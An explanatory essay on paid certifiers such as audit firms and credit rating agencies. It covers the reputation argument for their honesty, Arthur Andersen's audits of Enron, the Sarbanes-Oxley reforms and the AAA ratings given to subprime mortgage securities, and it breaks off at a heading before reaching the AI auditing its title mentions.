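# Paid certifiers that failed the public: credit rating agencies, audit firms and the lessons for auditing AI

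## What paid certifiers do and why people rely on them

A certifier is a firm that checks something and vouches for it to people who cannot check it themselves. Audit firms vouch for company accounts, credit rating agencies vouch for bonds, and a newer group of firms offers to vouch for AI systems. The assessed party is the company whose accounts, securities or AI system the certifier judges. The relying public is the investors, customers and citizens who act on the certifier's word. In most of these markets, the assessed party chooses and pays the certifier.

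Paid certification exists because sellers know more than buyers. Suppose a hundred companies offer shares and look alike to buyers. Half are worth 100 a share; the other half are worth 60 and have flattering accounts. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than 80, so every honest company loses 20 on each share it sells. Some honest companies will decide not to sell, which leaves buyers with a worse mix. Buyers cannot rely on a company's own claims, because the dishonest companies make the same claims as the honest ones, so an honest company will gladly spend part of that 20 on hiring an outsider to provide proof.

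People who rely on a paid certifier cannot inspect its work. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) recounts an earlier argument by Simunic and Nicholas Dopuch that investors never see the details of an audit, so an auditor's credibility has to depend on something they do see, such as the firm's name. The case for trusting paid certifiers depends mostly on how valuable their names are to them.

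### What auditors and rating agencies vouch for

A company's managers prepare its accounts. An auditor checks them by sampling transactions and asking banks and customers to confirm balances, then judges whether they follow the accounting rules. If the auditor has no reservations, it issues an unqualified opinion, which states that the accounts give a fair picture. This offers reasonable assurance, but not a guarantee, that the accounts contain no error large enough to mislead. The auditor does not vouch for every entry, the quality of the business or the share price.

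American standards require auditors to consider whether a company will survive another year, and to add a "going concern" warning if they have substantial doubt that it will. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found such warnings for 3.8% of 6,747 US companies in fiscal 1996. Margulies, in *Narrowing the Scope of Auditor Duties*, describes a suit against Ernst & Young over the collapse of Taurus Foods, a distributor of frozen meat. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that an auditor need not investigate conditions outside the client's books before deciding on a warning, but must weigh outside facts that it learns from the client or comes across.

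A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The highest grade, AAA, means that the agency sees almost no risk of loss. The agency does not judge whether the bond is cheap or easy to resell, and it does not audit the figures that the borrower supplies. False accounts are already false when the auditor signs them, but a rating is a forecast, so a single default on an AAA bond proves little. Even a careful forecaster of rare events will sometimes be wrong. Only the default rate across many AAA bonds shows whether the grade was reliable.

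### The reputation argument

Law and economics offers the standard explanation of why a firm that depends on its clients' fees would give them bad news. Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, treated investment banks and similar firms as intermediaries that lend their reputation to companies the market does not know. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. This literature defines a gatekeeper as a private party that can block wrongdoing by withholding its cooperation. As Langenbucher (2026) restates the reasoning in *AI Gatekeepers*, such a firm usually has less to gain from a client's misconduct than the client does, and more to lose. Its reputational capital is the future business it would lose if someone showed that it had vouched falsely, and no single client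 can pay enough to replace that business.

The best-known judicial version comes from Easterbrook (1990), in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*. Shareholders of Continental Illinois, a bank that needed some $2 billion of taxpayers' money in the 1980s, had accused its auditor of fraud. Easterbrook saw no motive, because two years of audit fees were far less than the firm would lose from "a perception that it would muffle a client's fraud". Another appeals court quoted the line in 1994, according to the case-law record in Go Syfert's *Khan v. Jenkins* (1990). The Seventh Circuit later went further, according to a law firm's summary, Foley's *Second Circuit and Seventh Circuit Affirm Dismissals*. It ruled that an auditor's interest in fees and in a good relationship with the client does not establish intent to deceive, even if the auditor knew of the fraud and kept quiet. Judges have thus used a prediction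 about auditors' behaviour to dismiss lawsuits, the other main threat that might keep auditors honest.

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, turned the argument into a calculation in 1981. Simunic and Stein set out her steps. An auditor gets cheaper at auditing a given company as it learns the business. Rival firms know this and bid below cost for the first year, a tactic known as low-balling, expecting to earn the money back later. Every established client therefore carries a stream of future profit that disappears if the client leaves, and a client who threatens to leave has a hold over the auditor. The profits on all the other clients pull the opposite way. They act as a bond that the auditor forfeits if it gives in to one client and the truth comes out. False vouching pays when

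G > p × R

where G is the profit the auditor expects from keeping this client, p is the chance of exposure, and R is the profit it would then lose on all its other clients. Take a firm that expects 2 million from one client and 40 million from the rest. The two sides balance at p = 2/40, or 5%. If the firm puts the risk of exposure above 5%, honesty pays better. If it puts the risk at 2%, the expected loss is only 0.8 million and the false opinion is the profitable one.

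DeAngelo concluded that bigger audit firms would be more independent, because a firm with more clients has more to lose if it is caught hiding a problem, while its gain from keeping any one client is no larger. Reynolds and Francis report that the biggest client of each of the five leading firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the combined sales of that firm's audit clients. If the firm's profits from its clients are roughly proportional to their sales, a chance of about one in 500 of being caught should be enough to keep it honest.

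But it is partners in local offices, not firms, who sign opinions. In the same data, the average client made up around 8% of its office's audited sales, and some offices had only one listed client. A partner might, for example, expect to earn 1 million over the coming years, with 800,000 from looking after a single client (G) and 200,000 from a share in the firm's other work (R). G is then four times R, so the inequality holds even if exposure is certain. This slightly overstates the partner's incentive, because exposure would normally end the income from the client too. Counting that loss, the break-even risk is G/(G + R), which is 80% for the partner and 4.8% for the firm, barely changed from before. The calculation also leaves out the partner's risk of losing a licence and possibly going to prison. Still, a false opinion can be a good bet for the partner who decides whether to sign it,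 even when it is a terrible one for the firm.

Reynolds and Francis tested whether audit offices go easy on the clients they depend on. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that were larger relative to their auditor's local office were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. Large clients also had less freedom in the accounting estimates that managers use to smooth profits. Reynolds and Francis's explanation is that a failed audit of a prominent client does the auditor more damage, both in court and in the local business community. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, when the commission was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting to their audit clients. The result is evidence that dependence on a client does not generally make auditors lenient.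 But the study estimated dependence from clients' sales, without counting consulting fees or looking at how any partner was paid, and an average over hundreds of offices is little guide to the rare office where keeping a client matters more than avoiding a failed audit.

R is the least certain number in the inequality. McLennan and Park's *The Market for Liars* models two types of auditor with identical technology, one of which starts out with a reputation. In a market like that, a reputation is worth protecting only while it earns the auditor extra profit, and if newcomers can compete that profit away, the auditor has nothing to lose. Barriers to entry high enough to protect the profit can also keep angry customers from leaving, because clients with only a few large firms to choose from may have nowhere better to go. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* gives the example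 of Deloitte, which remained one of the US government's largest contractors after New York State had banned it over its consulting work at Standard Chartered Bank. If exposure costs the firm in the worked example only a quarter of its other profits, the break-even risk rises from 5% to 20%.

Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, although the inequality requires only that an existing client be worth more than a vacancy. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor will discover a breach and report it. The bond affects reporting, but Simunic and Stein found its link to discovery very vague, and an honest auditor who never looks in the right place will still sign false accounts.

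### Who pays and who requires the certificate

Under the issuer-pays model, the party being assessed chooses and pays its certifier. Company audits work this way, and in 1978 a commission set up by the American accounting profession conceded that an auditor cannot be completely independent of a client that hires and pays it. Under the investor-pays model, the people who rely on the certificate pay for it.

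Rating agencies began with the second model. The economist Lawrence White tells the history in a 2010 article. John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads, and he and his competitors sold them to investors in thick manuals. Around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. White offers several possible reasons and treats none as settled. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual rather than each buy one. The bankruptcy of the railroad Penn Central in 1970 frightened bond buyers and made issuers more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them. The agencies may also have belatedly realized that issuers needed ratings for legal reasons.

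Those legal reasons dated from 1936, when American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. Regulatory reliance, where a rule makes a certificate legally necessary or gives it legal effect, creates demand that does not depend on accuracy. An issuer who needs the grade to sell to banks and insurers will buy it even if no investor believes it. But a legal requirement can also give a certifier more power over its clients. Reynolds and Francis note that the SEC does not accept accounts with a qualified or adverse audit opinion, so an auditor who refuses to sign can keep a company out of the public markets. Langenbucher argues that reputation works best where the client cannot proceed without the certifier's approval. Whether the requirement helps therefore depends on whether the client can switch to a more lenient certifier.

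When issuers pay for ratings, they can often choose which ones to publish. Seeking several ratings and publishing only the most favourable, known as ratings shopping, misleads investors even if every agency is honest. If three agencies each have a 20% chance of grading a bond too generously, and their mistakes are independent, an issuer who collects all three ratings and publishes the best has a 49% chance of showing investors an inflated grade (1 − 0.8³). Each agency risks only the damage to its reputation that an ordinary mistake would cause. Having investors pay removes the issuer's choice but brings back the problem of subscribers sharing ratings with people who haven't paid. Studies that compare ratings under the two systems give some idea of how much accuracy is at stake.

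### How a layperson can choose whom to trust

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

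People who rely on certifiers are usually worse off than Goldman's novice. They see one certificate, often a page long, and no rival expert disputing it, so they have no debate to judge. Even when several certifiers agree, their number is an unreliable guide. Goldman uses probabilities to argue that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two agencies that run similar models on the same figures from the same issuer may fail that test. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

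A certifier's interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap could come from companies choosing to fund studies of their more promising drugs. A reader who learns that an interested party paid still has good reason to trust a favourable verdict less, but under issuer-pays this is true of every certifier, so it doesn't help the reader choose among them.

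Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A layperson cannot predict an eclipse but can check whether it happens on the predicted day, and someone who keeps getting eclipses right must know something. Credit ratings can be checked in a similar way, because anyone can see a default once it happens, and American law has required rating agencies to disclose performance statistics since the 2008 crisis. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use any of Goldman's five criteria in the hard cases without the expertise they lack. In one of his examples, a driver can tell that the brake pads a mechanic has just fitted work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Audits are more like the brake pads, because a company with ten years of unqualified opinions may have kept honest accounts throughout or may be running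 a fraud that nobody has found.

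## Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the five leading audit firms, gave the Houston energy trader Enron an unqualified opinion every year. Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Enron had chosen Andersen and was paying it about $1 million a week.

The fullest account of Enron's accounting is *Report of Investigation* by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), a committee of Enron's own board. The committee could not compel anyone to talk, and Andersen and several central figures at Enron declined to answer most of its questions. The Andersen partner C.E. Andrews called the report "nothing more than a self-review", according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His criticism had some basis, because Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee while it approved some of the deals,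 although he took no part in judging the board. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a later report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had subpoena powers, took a similar view of the deals but judged the directors more harshly.

### How Enron hid debts and losses

Enron was making large investments that would not produce cash for years. More borrowing would have endangered the credit rating that its trading business needed, and issuing shares would have reduced earnings per share, so Enron preferred to hold the investments in separate entities whose debts did not appear in its own accounts.

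A company must normally consolidate an entity it controls, which means adding the entity's debts and losses to its own. Special purpose entities (SPEs), legal shells that hold particular assets or carry out a particular deal, could be an exception. A company could leave an SPE off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the SPE, invested at least 3% of its capital and kept that money at risk throughout. An SPE with $100 million could therefore borrow $97 million and stay off the company's balance sheet if the independent owner stood to lose the other $3 million. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff treated 3% as a minimum, and some deals needed more.

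Enron failed this test in 1997 with an SPE called Chewco. Enron did not have to consolidate an investment partnership called JEDI because it shared control with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership, so it needed a new partner to buy CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. It planned to use Chewco, whose manager, Michael Kopper, worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

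Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, and no outsider would invest. Kopper put in $125,000. Barclays Bank supplied $11.4 million under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays then required a $6.6 million cash deposit as security, which came from JEDI. The deposit meant that $6.6 million of the bank's money was not at risk, so at most $4.9 million could count as outside equity, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start.

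Andersen billed Enron $80,000 for reviewing the deal. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the firm had known $11.4 million came from a large bank and had concluded that Chewco passed the test, but had not known about the deposit. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. They found that Andersen's working papers recorded the $16.6 million payment from JEDI that funded the deposit, and that its auditors had traced the cash in JEDI's records. Even by its own account, Andersen approved the structure without establishing whether the bank's money was at risk.

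JEDI also owned 12 million Enron shares. A company generally may not count a rise in its own share price as income, but Enron did, using a formula it had apparently developed with Andersen. It recorded $126 million of such income in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares fell a year later, Enron did not record its $90 million portion of the loss, and its accountants said they had made that decision after discussions with Andersen.

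In 1999 Enron's board allowed Fastow to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with the company while he remained its finance chief. Late that year Enron sold interests in seven assets to the partnerships, which took the assets off its balance sheet and in some cases let it report a gain. It later bought five of them back. The partnerships made money on every deal, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Some evidence suggests that Enron had secretly promised to protect the partnerships against loss in three of the deals, which would mean that those three were never real sales.

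LJM1 also helped Enron protect its profit on Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought shares in Rhythms for $10 million. By May 1999 they were worth about $300 million, but Enron could not sell them before the end of the year. Enron gave some of its own stock to an SPE that LJM1 had funded, and the SPE promised to compensate Enron if the Rhythms shares fell. Andersen concluded that this SPE met the 3% test, but Andersen's chief executive later said that the firm had been wrong.

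The Raptors, four SPEs that Enron created with LJM2, applied the same idea to a large group of investments. LJM2 put $30 million into the first, and Enron contributed its own shares and rights to shares, worth about $537 million. Enron then paid the Raptor $41 million for an option on Enron stock, and after the two sides settled the option early, the Raptor paid LJM2 $41 million. LJM2 had its money back with a profit, but Enron kept counting the original $30 million as outside equity at risk.

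The hedging began only then. If one of Enron's investments lost $100 million, the Raptor owed Enron $100 million. Enron recorded this claim as a gain, which cancelled the loss in its accounts. An ordinary hedge works because somebody else bears the loss, but the Raptor had little to pay with except Enron's own shares. Powers and colleagues concluded that "Enron was hedging risk with itself".

The scheme depended on Enron's share price holding up, but in late 2000 the shares and the investments began falling together. By March 2001 two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. It avoided the charge by giving the Raptors rights to another $800 million of its stock. Over the five quarters to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported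 $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000 alone, the Raptors turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

Andersen's accountants advised on the Raptors from design to termination, for about $1.3 million. When Enron's managers presented the first Raptor to the finance committee, they listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and Andersen's review as one of the safeguards. The audit team later let Enron pool the four Raptors so that the stronger ones could cover for the weaker. Prosecutors wrote in the Department of Justice's brief in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that Andersen's own technical experts considered this a "black and white" violation of the accounting rules. Enron also overstated its equity by $1 billion by issuing stock and stock contracts to the Raptors in return for promises of payment. Enron's accountants said that Andersen had approved the entries for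 most of that sum, but Andersen apparently disputed this.

### What Andersen said in private

Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, briefed the directors on Enron's audit committee. Duncan had written in a note on the company's accounting practices, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits." A lawyer for another partner at the meeting confirmed that Duncan had conveyed this message. Andersen did not recommend any change, and no director asked for one. In 1999 and 2000 Andersen placed Enron in its highest category of client risk, and one of its comments was "Form over substance transactions".

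The directors remembered these briefings differently. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee, did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits. He said that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, "the usual expression was one of comfort". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen had given similar risk briefings once or twice a year. Investors did not know about the briefings and saw only the unqualified opinions.

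On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. An email the next day recorded a long discussion of Fastow's conflicts of interest, the size of the LJM deals and their effect on Enron's earnings. The partners described some of those earnings as "intelligent gambling". They kept Enron because Andersen appeared to have "the appropriate people and processes in place to serve Enron". A week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the Fastow partnerships and would issue an unqualified opinion.

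At Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his oversight role on the audit in March 2001. Prosecutors later described the removal of a top Andersen accountant whose advice Enron had disputed. The firm said the accountant was "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude". Enron's directors told Senate investigators that they had not known of Bass's removal or of any tension between the two companies.

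Andersen did internal auditing and consulting for Enron as well as the external audit. Jaedicke defended this close relationship because he thought that involving the auditors in complex deals from the beginning would help them get the accounting right. It probably did help them understand the deals, and Powers and colleagues had no doubt that Andersen was in a position to grasp every critical feature of the Raptors. On the Raptors, at least, Andersen gave the wrong opinion despite having the information it needed.

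### The collapse

Falling prices and newspaper stories brought the errors out. Once the Raptors had become hopeless, Enron closed them, and on October 16, 2001, it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's profits from the partnerships. Later that month the directors, responding to press reports, asked for a briefing on Chewco. Enron's staff and lawyers went through the documents and found the papers on the cash deposit, and on November 8 the company announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997. The figures in Powers and colleagues give the scale (in millions of dollars):

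| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

The restatement cut four years' profits by about a fifth but kept the $532 million of pre-tax earnings that Enron had recorded from the Raptors in 2000. Enron went bankrupt within a month of the restatement.

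Andersen had meanwhile started destroying documents. Its policy was to keep only the papers that supported the final audit opinion, but the Enron team had mostly ignored it. On October 12, when an SEC investigation looked likely, an in-house lawyer, Nancy Temple, suggested reminding the team of the policy, even though it also forbade destroying related material when litigation was threatened. On October 23, Duncan ordered the whole team to comply, knowing that the SEC had already asked Enron for documents. Staff shredded paper and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen.

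Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 for persuading its employees to destroy evidence. Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction the next month. A jury convicted the firm in June, and the court fined it $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. Andersen's clients had been leaving since the scandal broke, and by the end of the summer it had stopped auditing public companies.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on May 31, 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, an opinion by Rehnquist (2005). It did so because the trial judge had misdescribed the crime to the jury, according to *Arthur Andersen LLP v. U.S.* (2005), a summary by the legal newsletter Punch and Jurists. The judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". The charge was never about Andersen's audits, so the ruling did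 not clear them.

Andersen had failed as an auditor before Enron. In June 2001 it settled an SEC case over its audits of the rubbish collector Waste Management by paying $7 million, a record at the time but only about seven weeks of the fees Enron paid it. The SEC also censured Andersen and ordered it not to violate the securities laws again. In July the SEC accused Andersen's lead partner on the audit of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, over financial statements that it said were materially false or misleading. Enron kept Andersen as its auditor. Temple's notes show that by October the firm's lawyers feared a restatement at Enron would lead to a charge that it had broken the Waste Management order. Prosecutors saw this as a motive for the shredding. If they were right, the earlier penalty made Andersen afraid of being caught again, though it was too small and came too late to change how the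 firm audited Enron.

### Why Andersen went along

In the summer of 2002, much of the suspicion fell on consulting fees. The Congressional Research Service (2002) said an important question was whether "extensive consulting work" had compromised Andersen's independence. According to the Senate investigators, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Prosecutors put the total at $58 million.

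Langenbucher notes that John Coffee, a securities law scholar, thought auditors were especially likely to give in to a client that was also paying them for consulting. Part of the reason is that consulting gives managers a quiet way to punish an auditor. A listed company must announce a change of auditor, which may alarm investors, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anyone. Consulting can also leave auditors checking work their own firm has done. Andersen earned $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001 for advising on the Chewco and LJM deals, including the Raptors, and then had to judge the accounting for them.

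Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether non-audit fees compromise auditors. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their earnings. Hollis Ashbaugh and colleagues replied a year later that much of this result depended on how one measured earnings management. Mark DeFond and colleagues found no sign that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave distressed companies fewer going-concern warnings. These studies don't rule out a corrupting effect in a few extreme cases. But Enron would have been a very valuable client even without any consulting, because it paid $25 million a year for the audit.

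Dependence on a large client explains more, but at the level of the Houston office rather than the whole firm. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion a year, and Enron brought in well under 1% of it. DeAngelo's inequality implies that a firm in that position should not risk its reputation for one client. Enron's share of the Houston office's revenue must have been many times larger. More than 100 accountants worked on the Enron audit, and Duncan had a reputation as a strong "client advocate". Reynolds and Francis found in a large sample that offices were, if anything, stricter with their biggest clients, but this did not hold for Enron.

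But the Houston office did not act alone. Senior partners reviewed Enron in February 2001 and decided to keep it as a client, the firm gave in to Enron's complaints about Bass, and its national experts in Chicago were apparently involved in the accounting for the Raptors. The people who could have overruled Houston had much of the relevant information. They may have convinced themselves that the risk was manageable, which would fit the experiments on auditors' unconscious bias.

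Some critics, including Coffee, partly blame American accounting rules, which were detailed enough to reward literal compliance. A fixed 3% threshold encourages bankers and accountants to design entities with exactly 3% outside equity, and an auditor who objects has to explain which rule the design breaks. The Raptors fit this description well. Enron's managers told the finance committee that the first Raptor carried a risk of accounting scrutiny, and the corporate secretary's meeting notes read, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility."

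But Chewco and the Rhythms SPE failed even the literal test, which led Enron to restate its profits. The rules also required the outside investment to be substantive, and a federal appeals court had held in 1969 that following accounting rules is not conclusive if the accounts as a whole fail to present a company's position fairly. Andersen's experts had also found that pooling the Raptors plainly broke the rules. The rules gave Enron loopholes to exploit and gave Andersen arguments for approving the accounting, but they do not explain why a partner who objected to Enron's accounting lost the job of checking it. That looks much more like the influence of a client the firm did not want to lose.

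### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, including the internal auditing that Andersen had done for Enron. Auditors could still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approved. The act required the lead audit partner to change every five years. It also made destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendant had corruptly persuaded somebody else.

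The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect audits and punish violations. Until then the large firms had mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and took an extended look at the Houston office, but did not cover the work for Enron. PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the board gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so no audit firm can take its business to a more lenient inspector.

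Clients still choose and pay their auditors. The Act moved the decision from managers to an audit committee of independent directors, much as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had recommended. This should make it harder for a finance chief to threaten an auditor, but a committee can use its power over the auditor well only if it wants to hear bad news. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by Jaedicke, a distinguished accountant, and formally responsible for ensuring the auditor's independence. When a senator asked whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, Jaedicke answered, "They would not last very long if they did that." The committee's members never telephoned Andersen and rarely if ever contacted it outside official meetings.

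In May 2024, more than two decades after Enron's collapse, the SEC accused a small Colorado audit firm, BF Borgers, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of systematically failing to follow PCAOB standards in work that went into more than 1,500 company filings between 2021 and 2023. According to the SEC, the firm had staff copy working papers from earlier audits, change the dates and present them as new, and it recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it. Hundreds of companies had to find a new auditor.

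Consulting and dependence on one giant client had little to do with the BF Borgers case. The firm had many small clients, so by the reputation argument it should have had plenty to lose. But because regulations require audit opinions, companies will buy even a cheap one until somebody checks the work. BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB and subject to its inspections, yet it kept signing opinions for more than two years. The SEC's case shows that public enforcement can shut down a bad auditor, but investors had already relied on the firm's opinions in hundreds of filings.

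The PCAOB's position has since become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC appointed a largely new board in January 2026. It could do this because Congress placed the PCAOB under its supervision, so the independence of audit inspections depends partly on who runs the SEC.

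## AAA ratings of subprime mortgage securities

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records. In the early 2000s American banks bought these loans by the thousand, turned them into bonds and paid rating agencies to grade the bonds. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issued nearly all the ratings. Most of the bonds, by value, received AAA ratings. In July 2007 the agencies began cutting those ratings, often straight to junk. They had made much the same mistake as Andersen did at Enron, but on thousands of securities at once rather than with one client.

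Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006 (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*). By then Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating securities backed by pools of loans and other debts, compared with 32% from rating ordinary corporate bonds.

### How pooling and tranching work

A bank sells several thousand mortgages to a special purpose entity, the kind of legal shell that Enron used. The entity issues bonds and pays the bondholders from the borrowers' mortgage payments. If every bond had an equal claim on those payments, each would be as risky as the average loan. The bank instead divides the bonds into ranked slices called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first, and the junior tranche takes the first losses.

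Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two loans. Each pays $1, but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bank issues a junior tranche and a senior tranche of $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% risk (0.1 × 0.1). If they always coincide, its risk is 10% and the tranching has achieved nothing. In general,

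senior risk = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each loan's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, from 0 for independent loans to 1 for loans that always default together. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 2.8%. An analyst could know exactly how risky each loan was and still be wrong about the senior tranche by a factor of ten. Correlation doesn't change the total expected loss. It moves losses from the junior tranche, whose risk falls from 19% to 10% as ρ goes from 0 to 1, to investors who thought they had bought safety.

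If three independent loans each have a 10% risk of default, the three tranches have risks of 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in bonds safer than any of the loans. With thousands of loans, a bank can turn most of a pool of risky mortgages into AAA bonds, as long as the defaults are not too closely correlated. Fitch reported in 2007 that about 60% of securities structured this way worldwide had the top grade, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The agencies had gained their experience rating corporate bonds, which they could grade one company at a time without estimating how defaults were correlated.

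*Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (Pagano and Volpin, 2010) describes a typical deal that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2006. It contained 3,949 subprime loans made by New Century, worth $881 million in total. Goldman divided the deal into 17 tranches, and the five most senior, with almost 80% of the money, were rated AAA. These five would lose nothing until losses had wiped out the junior tranches, which made up the remaining 20% or so. If selling the house recovered half of each bad loan, about two in five borrowers would have to default before the AAA tranches lost any money.

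### How CDOs re-pooled the risky slices

The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks bought them from many different deals and pooled them again in a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which issued its own tranches, most of them rated AAA. Suppose a CDO buys the junior tranches of two separate two-loan pools, and each tranche has a 19% chance of failing. The CDO's senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail. If the two pools are independent, the chance of that is 3.6%, so the senior tranche looks safer than the original loans.

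Now suppose that each pool has one loan from California and one from Florida, and that loans from the same state always default together. The senior tranche of each original pool still has a 1% risk, because its two loans come from different states. But the two junior tranches fail together whenever the loans from either state default, so the CDO's senior tranche has a 19% risk, nearly twice that of a single mortgage. In the Goldman deal, 38% of the loans were from California and another 10.5% from Florida, and other subprime deals drew on the same booming states.

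Coval and colleagues also simulated a more realistic CDO. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds, with each bond having a 5% chance of default over five years, and combined the middle tranches, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of each pool. In the simulation, 94% of the CDO was rated AAA. When they raised the chance of default to 10%, the senior tranches of the original pools fell from AAA to the A range but lost only 0.01% of their expected value. A middle tranche of the CDO that had also been rated AAA lost half its expected value. The simulation assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, which understated the CDO's risk.

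Correlation was difficult to estimate, and the early methods were crude. Witt (2010), a former manager in Moody's CDO group, testified that in 2000 the firm rated CDOs of this kind with a model that treated defaults as independent. Moody's allowed for correlation by modelling the pool as if it contained fewer assets than it did. It adopted simulations in 2004, but somebody still had to choose the correlations, and subprime lending on this scale had never been through a national fall in house prices.

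### How a deal got its rating

Griffin and Tang (2009), in a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how CDOs were rated. The bank's structuring team drafted a deal that specified the size of each tranche and the assets the bank planned to buy. The agencies gave their software away, so the bank often knew roughly what rating to expect. It then sent its terms to one or more agencies. The bank had often not bought all the assets yet, so the analysts judged the pool on its projected characteristics.

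In the main test, the agency's model estimated how much of the pool, say 30%, might default in a disaster so rare that an AAA bond should survive it. The bank ran its own simulations, also with the agency's tools, to find how much of the pool could default before the tranche's investors lost money. A tranche that could withstand 30.72% passed. If it could withstand only 29%, the bank could make the tranche smaller, change the assets or argue with the agency about its assumptions. It could also pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

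A bank with this much information can build each tranche to pass by the smallest possible margin. Pagano and Volpin point out that such tranches will cluster at the weak end of every grade. A bank can also look for risks that the model misses. A model that used only a pool's average credit score, for example, would treat a pool of middling borrowers the same as a mixture of excellent and terrible ones, although the mixture would probably have more defaults. Statistical models do worst on deals designed by clever people who know how the models work. In a message that became notorious after the crisis, an S&P employee wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Varma, in *Structured by cows or by foxes?*, replies that deals designed by simpletons would be the least dangerous to rate, because their assets would be closer to a random sample.

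### What the agencies took on trust

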